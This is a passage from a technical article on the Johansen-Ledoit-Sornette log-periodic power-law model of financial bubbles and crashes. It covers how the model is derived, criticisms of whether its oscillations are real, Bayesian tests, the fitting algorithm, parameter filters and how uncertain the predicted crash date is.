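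These figures fit poorly with the group's preliminary finding that about a third of bubbles ended smoothly. If a price doubles during a bubble that has a one-in-three chance of ending without a crash, a crash must take 63% of the price, about twice the fall of October 1987. The mismatch is smaller if k refers only to the part of the price above fundamental value, because losing 63% of that part may mean a much smaller fall in the whole price.

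The same arithmetic shows how far t_c can be from the date of the crash. Take the curve from the first section with m = 0.5 and b = 0.5, on which the price rises by a factor of 2.72 over the last four years. If crashes take half the price, the hazard rate is 25% a year at the start, 50% a year when one year remains and 100% a year when three months remain. Out of 100 such bubbles,

- 63 crash more than a year before t_c;
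- 14 crash between a year and three months before t_c;
- 9 crash in the last three months;
- 14 reach t_c without a crash.

The critical time, t_c, is the most probable date of a crash only in the sense that the chance of a crash on any one day is highest at the very end. A crash before t_c, which Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette call "not very likely", happens here 86% of the time, and half of the bubbles crash more than 20 months early. A bubble that has already survived to three months before t_c has a 61% chance of reaching t_c without a crash.

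Johansen and Sornette use this lopsided distribution to explain why their fitted critical times tend to come late. In six cases between 1929 and 1998, the fitted t_c fell between a few days and nearly seven months after the market's peak. The direction agrees with the theory, but with the numbers above, gaps of more than a year should be common, and none of the six was that long. One possible reason is selection, since a bubble that crashes early has had little time to develop the acceleration that attracts an analyst's attention.

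### Other versions of the theory

The assumption about crash size affects which curve an analyst should fit. In *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit also consider a crash that removes a share of the gain above some reference price. If the reference price is 100 and the price has reached 200, a 30% crash then removes 30, instead of the 60 it would remove as a share of the full price, so the same hazard rate justifies only half as much growth. While the gain since the start of the data is modest, the price, rather than its logarithm, approximately follows the power law. In *Modeling the Stock Market prior to large crashes*, Johansen and Sornette fit the price for run-ups of about two years and its logarithm for run-ups of about eight.

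A larger change lets the price drive the hazard rate. The 2000 paper already includes a version in which the hazard rate rises faster when the price is high, to represent a loss of confidence that feeds on itself. Sornette and Andersen go further in *A Nonlinear Super-Exponential Rational Model of Speculative Financial Bubbles*, where herd buying makes the growth rate increase with the price. The zero-return condition then makes the hazard rate equal to the growth rate divided by the average crash size. *Critical Market Crashes* compares this "price-driven" model with the original "risk-driven" one.

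In the price-driven model, the price would become infinite at the singularity, so the chance of getting there without a crash is zero. Investors can still hold the asset because they do not know when the crash will come. Random shocks to the price keep moving the date of the singularity and sometimes deflate the bubble without a crash. The model agrees better with the evidence on trend-following and imitation, since buying pushes the price up directly. But it does not explain what causes a crash. The probability of a crash is calculated from the growth rate, assuming the market has priced the risk correctly.

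The original theory also assumes that rational investors know the critical time, t_c, exactly. Lin and Sornette relaxed this assumption in 2009 by letting t_c fluctuate randomly around a typical value. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) explain in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* that these fluctuations represent investors' uncertainty about when the bubble will end.

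In *Micro-foundation using percolation theory of the finite-time singular behavior of the crash*, Seyrich and Sornette (2016) try to derive the hazard rate's power law instead of borrowing it from the physics of magnets. They place traders at random on a square grid. Traders on adjacent squares belong to the same cluster, and everyone in a cluster holds the same opinion. As the grid fills, clusters merge, and when about 59% of the squares are occupied, a single cluster spans the grid. In the model, a crash happens when a cluster above a certain size switches from buying to selling.

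The crucial assumption is that a cluster of s traders switches with a probability proportional to s^a, with a greater than 1. If a were 1, merging clusters would not change the hazard rate, because two clusters of 10 would be as likely to produce a switch as one cluster of 20. If a is 2, the two small clusters contribute 200 in total and the large one 400, so the hazard rate climbs as clusters merge. Seyrich and Sornette support the assumption with research on the output of cities and small creative groups, which does not measure how often groups of investors change their minds. The output of cities grows with population to a power of 1.1 to 1.2, and the output of small creative groups grows with their size to a median power of about 4/3.

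In one simulation with crashes of 20%, the occupied share of the grid wandered randomly and the hazard rate rose sharply on four occasions. Two of these episodes ended in crashes, and in the other two the occupied share drifted back down without a crash. In another run, Seyrich and Sornette added ordinary price noise, and one of the four crashes came while the hazard rate was low.

The derivation only partly supports the standard curve. On a square grid, it produces the infinite hazard rate and finite price that the curve requires at t_c only if a is between about 1.06 and 1.45. If a is smaller, both stay finite. The simulations use a = 2, which would make the price infinite at the threshold if the grid were infinitely large. The price also becomes infinite when Seyrich and Sornette let a differ between groups. Like the original theory, their model assumes that traders become more connected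 as a bubble develops.

### Objections to the theory

Soon after the model appeared, the physicist Kirill Ilinski criticised its economic half in *Critical Crashes?* (1999). He argued that people buy into a bubble because they expect the price to rise, so a model in which the expected return is zero cannot describe them. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit replied that he had confused the average return on days without a crash with the average over all days. In the earlier example, the price rises 0.2% on every day without a crash, and the average is zero only when the rare day with a 20% loss is included. This answers the objection logically, but buyers in a boom may not weigh the possible loss so carefully. In defence of the model, Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit argue that the market as a whole may price risk well even if individuals do not.

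Ilinski also objected that real investors dislike risk, so they demand more than a break-even return, and that their view of the risk keeps changing during a bubble. Johansen and colleagues answered that a constant dislike of risk does not change the shape of the curve. If investors treat a crash as three times as likely as it is, then μ = 3kh, and the price still follows a power law that ends at t_c. They added that perceptions of risk do change in their model, because the risk itself changes.

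If investors demand more than the break-even return for bearing crash risk, the price curve may keep the same shape, but the implied crash probabilities change. For a price that rises by a factor of 2.72 and crashes of 20%, tripling that return raises the chance of reaching t_c without a crash from under 1% to 19%. For a price that doubles and crashes of 30%, a demand for about twice the break-even return would be enough to produce the one-in-three rate of smooth endings. The price curve reveals only the product of crash size, hazard rate and investors' dislike of risk, so a steep curve could mean that a large crash is fairly likely, that a small one is very likely, or that investors are nervous.

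Feigenbaum finds the reply incomplete for another reason. In standard theory, the compensation that investors demand varies with their circumstances, because an extra dollar is worth more to them in hard times. Sornette and Andersen allow the premium to rise in proportion to the return, which again only rescales the hazard rate, but the premium could vary in other ways that cancel the pattern the hazard rate is supposed to produce in prices. If investors demanded less compensation for a given risk as a boom went on, for example, price growth could stay constant while the danger of a crash increased.

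Ilinski questioned the imitation half of the theory. He doubted that speculators who trade by the minute and fund managers who plan over years would copy each other for years before a crash, and thought it more likely that they all react to the same news. Johansen and colleagues replied that shared news gives nobody an advantage, so traders rely on what they learn from a few trusted colleagues, and that the media mostly reflect the market's mood. With the second point they concede a good deal, because if the media do most of the coordinating, the detailed structure of the network of traders, which the theory needs for its oscillations, matters less.

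The model also implies that the expected price can never fall before the crash, because the hazard rate cannot be negative. Hans-Christian Graf von Bothmer and Christian Meister turned this into a restriction on the fitted parameters in *Predicting critical crashes?* (2002). Bree and Joseph later pointed out that many of the group's published curves slope downwards at times, and concluded that compensation for crash risk could not be the mechanism behind those bubbles. Random noise can make the actual price fall, but the fitted curve is supposed to represent the expected price.

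Sornette and colleagues call the point "well taken and convincing". They suggest that some bubbles obey the zero-return condition and others do not, and note that most newer studies impose the restriction. This answer preserves the curve but weakens the theory behind it, because if the curve also fits bubbles that break the condition, a good fit is no evidence that investors are being compensated for crash risk.

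The same paper limits the theory to "endogenous" crashes, those that grow out of a bubble rather than sudden news. Johansen and Sornette classed 25 of the 49 exceptionally large drawdowns they had examined as endogenous and 22 as responses to outside events. The other two were part of a long Japanese decline. The theory therefore leaves nearly half of these falls unexplained.

It is less clear whether the comparison with magnets explains anything. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues saw no convincing theoretical model behind the idea that crashes are critical points. The group included Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who had co-written one of the two founding papers of 1996. Jhun and colleagues are more sympathetic, but they agree that the power law for the hazard rate is an assumption inspired by physics rather than derived from how traders behave. They also observe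 that nothing in the network favours selling over buying, so the theory doesn't explain why sudden agreement should lead to a crash rather than a leap in prices.

In physics, universality is what makes the comparison convincing. Fluids and magnets have exactly the same exponents near their critical points, which shows that their microscopic details do not matter there. Johansen and Sornette's fits give a different exponent for each crash, with m = 0.45 for 1929, 0.33 for 1987 and 0.60 for 1998. Taken literally, these values imply that a typical trader followed 1.5 others before the 1987 crash and 2.5 before the 1998 one. They attribute the spread to noise, and Sornette told the philosophers that universality is generally weaker in systems far from equilibrium.

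Jhun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model offers a causal explanation. They count one thing as a cause of another if changing the first would change the second. In the model, breaking up the long chains of influence among traders would make a crash less likely, so those chains are a cause in this sense. A regulator might restrict the flow of information between certain large banks when the warning pattern appears. Briefly halting trading might help little, because it leaves the network of traders intact and may alert everyone to the danger at the same time.

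Jhun and colleagues assume that the model fits the data well, which they do not set out to test. Their argument also depends on a network that nobody has observed before a major crash. They infer its hierarchical structure from the accelerating oscillations in prices, so their explanation is no stronger than the evidence that those oscillations are real.

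## Why does the fitted curve oscillate, and are the oscillations real?

The smooth curve that accelerates towards t_c has four parameters. Sornette's group adds three more to describe swings above and below it, and the result is the LPPLS model:

ln p = A + B (t_c − t)^m + C (t_c − t)^m cos[ω ln(t_c − t) − φ].

B is −b in the earlier notation, and φ has nothing to do with the feedback multiplier from the second section.

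| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| t_c | the critical time, when the acceleration and the swings both end |
| A | the logarithm of the price at t_c |
| B | the size of the accelerating rise (negative in a bubble) |
| m | how sharply growth accelerates; a smaller m puts more of the rise at the end |
| C | the size of the swings |
| ω | how quickly the cycles shorten |
| φ | the position of the peaks and troughs within the cycle |

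The swings are log-periodic, which means that they repeat at regular intervals of ln(t_c − t), the logarithm of the time remaining. One cycle passes whenever ω ln(t_c − t) falls by 2π, and that happens when the time remaining shrinks by the factor

λ = exp(2π/ω).

If ω is 9.06, λ is 2, so each cycle uses up half of the time that remained at its start. If one trough comes 32 weeks before t_c, the next ones come 16, 8, 4 and 2 weeks before it. The swings also get smaller, because C multiplies (t_c − t)^m. With m = 0.5 and a first trough 8% below the smooth curve, the pattern looks like this:

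| Trough, weeks before t_c | Weeks until the next trough | Depth below the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 8% |
| 16 | 8 | 5.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 4% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% |

These are low points relative to the smooth curve, and the fitted price can reach them without falling. With these values of m and ω, it falls only if |C| is more than about 5.5% of |B|. Otherwise it rises more slowly for a while. The JLS model does not allow the fitted price to fall.

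The oscillations give an analyst a second way to estimate t_c. Suppose troughs occur in weeks 0, 16 and 24. The gaps are 16 and 8 weeks, so λ is 2, the remaining gaps should be 4, 2, 1 and so on, and t_c falls in week 32. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, stress that the oscillations give a much better estimate of t_c than the smooth curve alone. But the method depends on locating the troughs correctly. If noise moves the third trough one week earlier or later, the estimate changes to week 28 or week 37.

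### Discrete scale invariance

A pure power law is scale invariant, meaning it looks the same at every magnification. If you plot how far the smooth curve is below its final height over the last 32 weeks, and then over the last 20 weeks, you can stretch the second chart to match the first exactly.

With oscillations and λ = 2, the last 16 weeks still match the last 32, and so do the last 8. The last 20 do not, because the troughs fall in the wrong places. The curve matches itself only at magnifications of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is discrete scale invariance. In symbols, with x for the time remaining, a function has this property if

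f(x) = μ f(λx)

for one particular λ and its powers, where μ is a constant. The general solution is x^m multiplied by any function that repeats each time ln x increases by ln λ. The LPPLS formula uses the simplest such function, a constant plus a cosine. It is also what results if the exponent m becomes a complex number, m + iω, because the real part of x^(m+iω) is x^m cos(ω ln x).

Sornette began looking for log-periodic oscillations in 1991, while working on the failure of pressure tanks for the European Ariane rockets, and later looked for them in earthquakes and stock markets. He and Johansen warn that these oscillations do not by themselves indicate a critical point, because many systems far from one also show them. Even if the oscillations in prices are real, connecting them with crashes requires a theory of their cause.

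### Two proposed causes

The first proposed cause is a hierarchy among traders. In their 2000 paper, Johansen and colleagues solve their imitation model on a network called a diamond lattice, which starts as two linked traders. Each round replaces every link with a diamond of four links, with the two existing traders at opposite corners and two new traders at the others. The network has 4 traders after one round, 12 after two and 44 after three, and the earliest members have the most connections. Because the network grows in whole rounds, it has discrete scale invariance, and its susceptibility oscillates log-periodically as imitation approaches the critical strength.

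To apply this mathematical result to prices, Johansen and colleagues rely on the same assumptions as for the smooth curve and also assume that real traders form something like this hierarchy. One of the earlier assumptions is that the time remaining until t_c can stand for the distance from the critical strength. Chang and Feigenbaum (2004) note in *A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* that nobody has rigorously established this. Johansen and colleagues argue for the hierarchy by analogy, pointing out that market participants range from individuals to pension funds, with whole currency areas above them. They add that this does not imply a strict hierarchy.

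In the second explanation, which needs no hierarchy, Sornette and Cauwels describe a contest between value investors and trend-followers. Value investors buy when an asset looks cheap, which pushes the price up. Trend-followers notice the rise and join in, so the price overshoots. Once the asset looks expensive, value investors sell, the price turns, and trend-followers add to the fall. Traders act only once a signal is strong enough, so the speed of the swings depends on their size, and the swings come faster as the bubble grows.

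Ide and Sornette turned this contest into a pair of equations and showed that the solution reaches a singularity with approximately log-periodic oscillations. A companion paper, *Theory of self-similar oscillatory finite-time singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, applies the same mechanism to population growth and the failure of materials. Here the oscillations do follow from the traders' behaviour, but Ide and Sornette assume the strength and form of that behaviour instead of measuring it. Their equations also contain no random noise, but Chang and Feigenbaum reason that real prices would presumably vary around the path the equations describe. If so, expected daily returns should oscillate under either explanation, and an economist can test for that.

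### Similar ratios across crashes

The group's main evidence is that λ is similar across crashes. In 1999, Johansen and colleagues fitted eight cases: Wall Street in 1929, 1987 and 1998, Hong Kong in 1997, and four falls of the dollar against other currencies in 1985 and 1998. In seven of them λ was between 2.2 and 2.8, and for the dollar against the Swiss franc it was 3.4. They conclude that this agreement "cannot be accidental". Each fit ran from the lowest price at the start of the bubble to the highest price before the crash, so it required knowing when the peak occurred.

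Johansen and colleagues then tested the oscillations separately. They subtracted the smooth curve and rescaled the remainder, which should have left a plain cosine in ln(t_c − t). They looked for it with a Lomb periodogram, which fits cosines of many frequencies to unevenly spaced data and measures how well each one matches. All eight cases had a peak near 1.1 cycles per unit of ln(t_c − t), which corresponds to a λ of about 2.5. The confidence level would be well above 99.99% if the noise were independent from day to day and followed a bell curve, but they acknowledge that they do not know what the noise is like.

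By 2001, Sornette and Johansen had 20 cases. All had frequencies within 1.1 ± 0.2 except three from Hong Kong, which fell slightly outside. That range corresponds to λ between about 2.2 and 3.0.

Two control experiments supported the view that the oscillations are real. In the first, researchers fitted fifty randomly chosen 400-week stretches of the Dow Jones index. Eleven fits were about as close as those for 1929 and 1987, and six of these also had similar parameters. All six came from periods before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987, and the researchers had not known about the 1962 fall beforehand. In the second, they generated 1,000 artificial series with GARCH, a standard model in which calm and turbulent spells alternate. The parameters resembled those of real crashes in 66 series, but the researchers excluded 64, mainly because they had only one or two oscillations. The rate of false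 signals is therefore 0.2% if one accepts these exclusions and 6.6% otherwise.

Chang and Feigenbaum report that Sornette and Zhou later fitted every window of a given length. The value of ω averaged 6.4 in windows that ended in crashes and differed significantly from its values in other windows. This is stronger evidence than a list of crashes because it includes periods without crashes.

The physicist James Feigenbaum, who co-wrote the other founding paper of 1996, doubts this evidence in his reply to Sornette and Johansen, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001). He suspects that they get similar values because they accept only fits within a chosen range. When they searched Hong Kong prices for warnings, for instance, they required ω to be between 6 and 9, which forces λ to be between 2.0 and 2.85. He also objects that the periodogram is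 not an independent check, because it takes t_c and the smooth curve from the original fit and so is bound to show the oscillation that the fit already found.

His own best fits for 1980 to 1987 show how much the result depends on the choice of range. One had ω = 9.64. Another had ω = 2.24, which implies a λ of 16.5, and matched prices slightly better. Sornette and Johansen would have rejected the second fit because its λ was huge and its exponent was above 1. They said they were "obviously not going to divulge our technique and methodology for crash prediction", which made it hard for anyone else to check how they selected fits.

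### Oscillations from noise

Prices accumulate past shocks, and accumulated noise tends to produce slow waves. Graf v. Bothmer, in *Significance of log-periodic signatures in cumulative noise*, shows that random walks often have large peaks at low frequencies in the standard periodogram. He derived a corrected version that treats all frequencies equally and applied it to the S&P 500's decline after August 2000, in which Sornette and Zhou had found log-periodic swings. Of 203 two-year stretches of the index, 12 (5.9%) had a peak at least as high as the one in that decline within the frequency range that Sornette and Zhou had searched. With a range about four times as wide, the share rose to 28%. The result is borderline at best, and it depends on having a reason to ignore the higher frequencies.

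*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) likewise found that the significance of the spectral peaks depended on the type of noise assumed, in this case for two bubbles on the Tehran stock exchange. The peaks were significant if the noise was independent from day to day. If each day's deviation partly carried over to the next, noise alone would produce such peaks 27% of the time in the first bubble and 13% in the second. The paper concludes that log-periodic behaviour was present in both bubbles, but its own tests do not support this.

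Another safeguard is to count the cycles. *A case study of speculative financial bubbles* calculates the number as

(ω/2π) × ln[(t_c − first date)/(t_c − last date)],

and argues that three are usually enough to rule out noise. With ω = 9.06 and data from 32 weeks to 2 weeks before t_c, there are four. Of the 45 South African price series in the study, 25 passed this test, but only five of those also showed significant acceleration. If the test is sound, oscillations are common outside bubbles, and if it is not, they are easy to find in noise.

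*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026), which studies networks, not markets, suggests that the three-cycle rule is too weak. Its fitting program found at least three cycles in 85% of 40 artificial smooth power laws and 60% of 40 artificial series of pure noise. Adding tests of whether the oscillations significantly improved the fit removed all of these false positives without rejecting any genuine oscillations.

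### Feigenbaum's test on daily returns

To avoid accumulated noise, Feigenbaum tested daily changes in the logarithm of the S&P 500. The pattern should also appear in these changes, because the oscillating hazard rate in the JLS model makes expected returns oscillate. He fitted a nine-parameter version of the curve to 1,958 daily changes from January 1980 to September 1987, allowing for steady growth and weekends. He then fitted 20 simulated random walks the same way to see how often chance produced terms as strong as those in the real data.

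| Term and data | Simulations with a term at least as strong |
|---|---|
| Oscillation, all data | 1 of 20 |
| Acceleration, all data | 6 of 20 |
| Oscillation, data to June 1986 | 5 of 20 |
| Oscillation, data to June 1986, with cycle timing taken from the full fit | 14 of 20 |

The oscillation was borderline significant when the fit used all the data and clearly insignificant when it left out the last year or so. The best fit to the shorter sample also put t_c in June 1986, about two weeks after the data ended and 16 months before the crash.

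Sornette and Johansen replied that leaving out the last 15% of the data is a poor way to study a critical point, because the signal is strongest there. They would also have rejected the shorter fit, since one of its parameters was a time span of 1,285 years. They attributed the weak acceleration to the difficulty of measuring a trend in noisy data. Feigenbaum answered that the first argument assumes the market was approaching a critical point, which is what it should prove. He had wanted to know whether the pattern was present throughout the period. He added that the group itself often leaves out the last weeks or months before a crash.

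The test is too weak to show that the oscillations were absent, because the expected signal is roughly a tenth the size of ordinary daily noise. With only 20 simulations, even the difference between one and five could be due to chance. But if the pattern becomes detectable only in the last year, an investor several years into a boom can't use it to predict how long the boom will last. Sornette and Johansen say that their own predictions used data ending within a few months of t_c, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which months those are.

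### Bayesian comparisons

Chang and Feigenbaum used a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the observed data are under one model than under another. The calculation averages each model's fit over a range of plausible parameter values chosen beforehand, called a prior, so one excellent fit does little to help a flexible model if most of its other plausible curves fit badly.

A Bayesian study compared the JLS model with steady growth plus random noise, using daily S&P 500 returns from January 1983 to 16 October 1987. With wide priors and time measured in trading days, the Bayes factor was 0.75, slightly in favour of steady growth. With narrow priors centred on values from conventional curve-fitting, and time measured in calendar days, it was 0.0066, or about 150 to 1 against the JLS model. The published version, *A Bayesian analysis of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*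 (2007), uses the narrow priors only as a robustness check, because those priors came from the same data.

These comparisons left out the model's predictions about the crash itself. When Chang and Feigenbaum included them, the factor with wide priors rose to 1.96, because the JLS model makes a crash more likely near t_c, while the alternative gives it the same small probability every day. Neither 0.75 nor 1.96 is strong evidence for either model.

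The comparison also doesn't isolate the oscillations, because the steady-growth model has no acceleration either. A more relevant result from Chang and Feigenbaum is that, with wide priors, the data barely changed their estimates of the oscillations' frequency, size and phase. The average ω was 6.40 before they used the data and 6.43 afterwards, with the same spread. Returns before the 1987 crash therefore contained almost no information about the oscillations. One crash is a small sample, though, and they suggest that analyzing many crashes jointly might reveal more.

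Lin, Ren and Sornette (2009), in *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals*, replied that the original model's assumption about noise was wrong. In that model, every random shock moves the price permanently, so the price can wander far from the curve. They assumed instead that the price drifts back toward the curve, closing about 3% of the gap each day, or half of it in about a month. Under this assumption, the data from January 1984 to September 1987 were about 150 times as probable under the LPPLS model as under steady growth. With the original noise, they reproduced Chang and Feigenbaum's negative result, so the new assumption accounts for the different result.

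However, Lin and colleagues did not give the steady-growth model the same tendency to drift back, so the factor of 150 combines the benefit of an accelerating curve with the benefit of the new noise. To separate the two, they would have had to test steady growth with the new noise. They also based some of their priors on the same data.

They ran their model without the oscillations. The table gives the natural logarithm of the probability of the data under each model, with the range from repeated calculations. A difference of 1 means the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the model with the higher value.

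| Model | Log probability |
|---|---|
| Steady growth, permanent shocks | 3169.8 to 3170.1 |
| Acceleration only, drifting back | 3175.5 to 3178.4 |
| Acceleration and oscillations, drifting back | 3173.5 to 3177.0 |

The model without oscillations did at least as well. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extra parameters in a small sample, and conclude that the result supports acceleration as a characteristic of bubbles. The penalty is fair, though, because extra parameters make it easier to fit noise.

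### Keeping only the acceleration

The group defines a bubble only by faster-than-exponential growth, so the definition does not depend on the oscillations. But Graf v. Bothmer points out that a smooth power law is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth in practice, as it was before the 1987 crash, and that the oscillations were supposed to help tell the two apart.

Dropping the oscillations gives a simpler curve with fewer ways to fit noise, but the analyst then needs other evidence that growth accelerated, and the estimate of the critical time, t_c, is usually less precise. If the swings are accidental, however, including them makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

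## How is the curve fitted, and how does a fit become a warning?

Fitting the full LPPLS curve means estimating seven parameters from a few hundred noisy prices. Analysts usually use least squares, which looks for the values that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the logarithm of the price. For years this was hard to do reliably, because the search could get stuck on a curve that fitted better than similar curves but worse than a very different one.

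Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, removed most of the difficulty by rewriting the oscillation. A cosine with a phase equals a plain cosine plus a plain sine:

C cos[ω ln(t_c − t) − φ] = C1 cos[ω ln(t_c − t)] + C2 sin[ω ln(t_c − t)],

where C1 = C cos φ and C2 = C sin φ. With y for the logarithm of the price, the curve becomes

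y = A + B f + C1 g + C2 h,

where f = (t_c − t)^m, g = f cos[ω ln(t_c − t)] and h = f sin[ω ln(t_c − t)].

Once t_c, m and ω have trial values, f, g and h are columns of known numbers, one entry per day. Finding A, B, C1 and C2 is then an ordinary linear regression. Over N days, the best values solve four equations:

A N + B Σf + C1 Σg + C2 Σh = Σy

A Σf + B Σf² + C1 Σfg + C2 Σfh = Σfy

A Σg + B Σfg + C1 Σg² + C2 Σgh = Σgy

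A Σh + B Σfh + C1 Σgh + C2 Σh² = Σhy

The whole algorithm is short:

1. Choose a first day t1 and a last day t2, and take the logarithm of each price between them.
2. Pick trial values for t_c (later than t2), m and ω, and compute f, g and h for every day.
3. Solve the four equations for A, B, C1 and C2.
4. Add up the squared gaps between the data and the curve.
5. Adjust t_c, m and ω with a standard local search, such as the Nelder-Mead method, until no small change reduces the sum.
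6. Repeat from other starting values and keep the curve with the smallest sum.

The older search also had to find φ, and a change in φ can largely offset a change in ω. Suppose the data run from 224 days to 14 days before t_c. Raising ω by 1 shifts the wave by ln 224, or 5.4 radians, at the start of the data and by ln 14, or 2.6 radians, at the end. A full cycle is 6.3 radians. If φ stays fixed, the wave moves in and out of alignment with the data as ω changes, and each partial match creates another low point in the error. The regression finds the best phase for each ω, which removes most of these low points.

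Filimonov and Sornette checked this on six-month windows of the Shanghai Composite index from 1999 to 2011. They found at most three distinct low points for m and ω in any window, and most windows that looked like bubbles had only one. It took no more than 20 random starts to find them all. Earlier studies had relied on broad exploratory searches, which could not guarantee finding the best curve.

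### Which fits count

A search always returns some curve, even when the price has no bubble. Analysts therefore keep only qualified fits, whose parameters pass preset filters. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (Filimonov, Demos and Sornette, 2016) and *Lagrange regularisation approach to compare nested data sets* (Demos and Sornette, 2017) use the same limits on m and ω. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) allows much wider ranges but adds other tests.

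| Filter | Filimonov and colleagues | Demos and Sornette | Shu and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| ω | 6 to 13 | 6 to 13 | 2 to 25 |
| Damping, m\|B\|/(ω\|C\|) | at least 0.8 | none | at least 1 |
| t_c | no filter | within one window length of t2, before or after | up to a fifth of the window length after t2 |
| Number of oscillations | none | none | at least 2.5 half-cycles |
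| Largest gap between fitted and actual price | none | none | 15% |

The limits on m come from the theory. If m were negative, the price would become infinite at t_c, and if m were above 1, growth would slow down. Bree and Joseph proposed a stricter approach, in which the analyst fits m without limits and rejects the bubble diagnosis if the best value is above 1. Sornette and colleagues saw merit in this but replied that prices are too noisy for the single best fit to be reliable.

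The limits on ω come mostly from experience. A very slow wave can absorb part of the trend, and a very fast one can fit random noise. But the lower limit of 6 is strict. Filimonov and colleagues cite a compilation of past bubbles in which ω was roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 6.35 and a standard deviation of 1.55. About 41% of such a distribution lies below 6, so the filter would reject many of the bubbles that researchers used to justify it.

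The damping condition keeps the slope of the curve, and with it the crash hazard rate, from turning negative. The smooth part of the curve adds m|B| to the slope, and the oscillation can subtract up to |C|√(m² + ω²), both multiplied by the same power of the time remaining. Because ω is much larger than m, the square root is almost equal to ω, so the slope stays positive if m|B| is at least ω|C|.

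Filimonov and colleagues relax the limit from 1 to 0.8, arguing that the stricter limit assumes an instantaneous crash, while real crashes take weeks or months. But at 0.8, the fitted curve falls during part of every cycle, which the JLS model does not allow.

The strict condition limits |C| to 5.2% of |B| when m and ω take their average values from past bubbles, 0.33 and 6.35. In the artificial data of *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, a combined test detected oscillations 85% of the time when their size was 2% of the power-law term, and every time when it was 5% or more. Market noise may differ from the noise in that data, but the range of oscillations that are large enough to detect and still allowed by the theory may be narrow.

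To guard against noise, Shu and Zhu describe a minimum of 2.5 half-cycles, or 1.25 full cycles, well short of the three that the South African study recommended. But the equation they print has a different coefficient and would accept 0.8 of a cycle, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two minimums.

Counting cycles also favours critical times very close to the last day of data. For a 750-day window with ω = 6 and t_c one day after the last price, the formula gives 6.3 cycles. Two of them fall in the final seven days, where daily prices are too far apart to show them.

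Shu and Zhu also require the oscillation to pass a Lomb test and the gaps between price and curve to tend to return towards zero. They allow t_c to fall at most a fifth of the window length after the window ends, because forecasts become less reliable further ahead.

### From fits to an indicator

A single qualified fit may depend on an arbitrary starting date, so analysts fit the curve over many windows that start on progressively later days but all end on the day being assessed. The confidence indicator is the share of these windows that produce a qualified fit.

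For example, windows of 750, 745, 740 and so on down to 130 trading days make 125 windows. If 30 of them yield a qualified fit, the indicator is 30/125, or 24%. The analyst then moves the last day forward and repeats the procedure, using only prices available by that date.

The 24% is the share of windows that showed a qualified bubble, not the probability of a crash. The 30 fits are not independent, because windows overlap. The 750-day and 745-day windows share 745 prices, so a single unusual month can affect most of the results. Readings are often low even near well-known peaks. In Shu and Zhu's study of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, the highest reading was 27% in 2007. On 11 June 2015, the day before the market peaked, it was about 12%. To interpret a reading, an analyst needs to know how often prices without bubbles produce one as high.

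The short-, medium- and long-scale indicators are the same share calculated separately for windows of different lengths, with boundaries the analyst chooses. Suppose the 125 windows divide into 34 short ones of under 300 days, 40 medium ones of 300 to 495 days and 51 long ones. If all 30 qualified fits come from short windows, the short-scale indicator is 88% and the other two are zero. The acceleration is then recent, which the overall share of 24% would not show.

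The same curve can describe an accelerating fall. When B is positive, the price drops faster and faster as t_c approaches, and analysts expect the fall to end in a rebound. *Exploring the Endogenous Nature of Meme Stocks* (2021) describes such a negative bubble as the mirror image of an ordinary one. The negative-bubble indicator counts qualified fits with a positive B, and the ordinary indicator counts those with a negative B. For the CSI 300, the negative-bubble indicator reached about 16% on 10 December 2012. The index had hit a low a week earlier, and it rose 27% from that low by the end of February.

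### How uncertain is the critical time?

Even when a search reliably finds the best curve for the data, very different curves may fit almost as well. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, studied this problem in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash. They measured how quickly the error grows as different combinations of parameters move away from their best values. For log prices, the error grew about two billion times as steeply for the most sensitive combination as for the least sensitive one. Such a model is called sloppy, because some combinations of its parameters can change a great deal with little effect on the fit.

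The error was least sensitive along a direction that was almost entirely t_c, the parameter a forecaster most wants to know. This result depends partly on units. If Brée and colleagues had measured t_c in years instead of days, the error would have grown about 133,000 times as steeply along that axis, and t_c would have ranked much higher in sensitivity.

One simulation generated 1,000 artificial price series from a known LPPLS curve resembling the Hang Seng in 1987, and added noise in which each day's deviation mostly carried over to the next. About 60 trading days before t_c, the average estimate of t_c across all the series settled on the true date. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of the individual estimates was about half the time remaining until t_c.

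With 60 days left, the standard deviation is 30 days. The 95% range runs from today to about 120 days ahead, and the 80% range from about 22 to 98 days ahead. Brée and colleagues print an 80% range only half as wide, which does not match their standard deviation. These estimates come from a favourable case, since the artificial prices did follow the curve and the 1987 crash was the one the curve fitted best.

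They also criticise varying the window and treating the spread of fitted critical times as a forecast interval. The estimates spread out because t_c is sloppy, but the spread need not match the true uncertainty. When they fitted real prices without the oscillations, t_c was only slightly less precise.

Sornette and colleagues accept that the model is sloppy but think this is manageable if the analyst searches widely and keeps many good solutions. To support this, they generated artificial series of 240 days with a true t_c on day 300. For 200 series with normally distributed noise, the ten best fits to each gave estimates of t_c that averaged day 296, with a standard deviation of 20 days. Noise with more extreme values gave nearly the same result.

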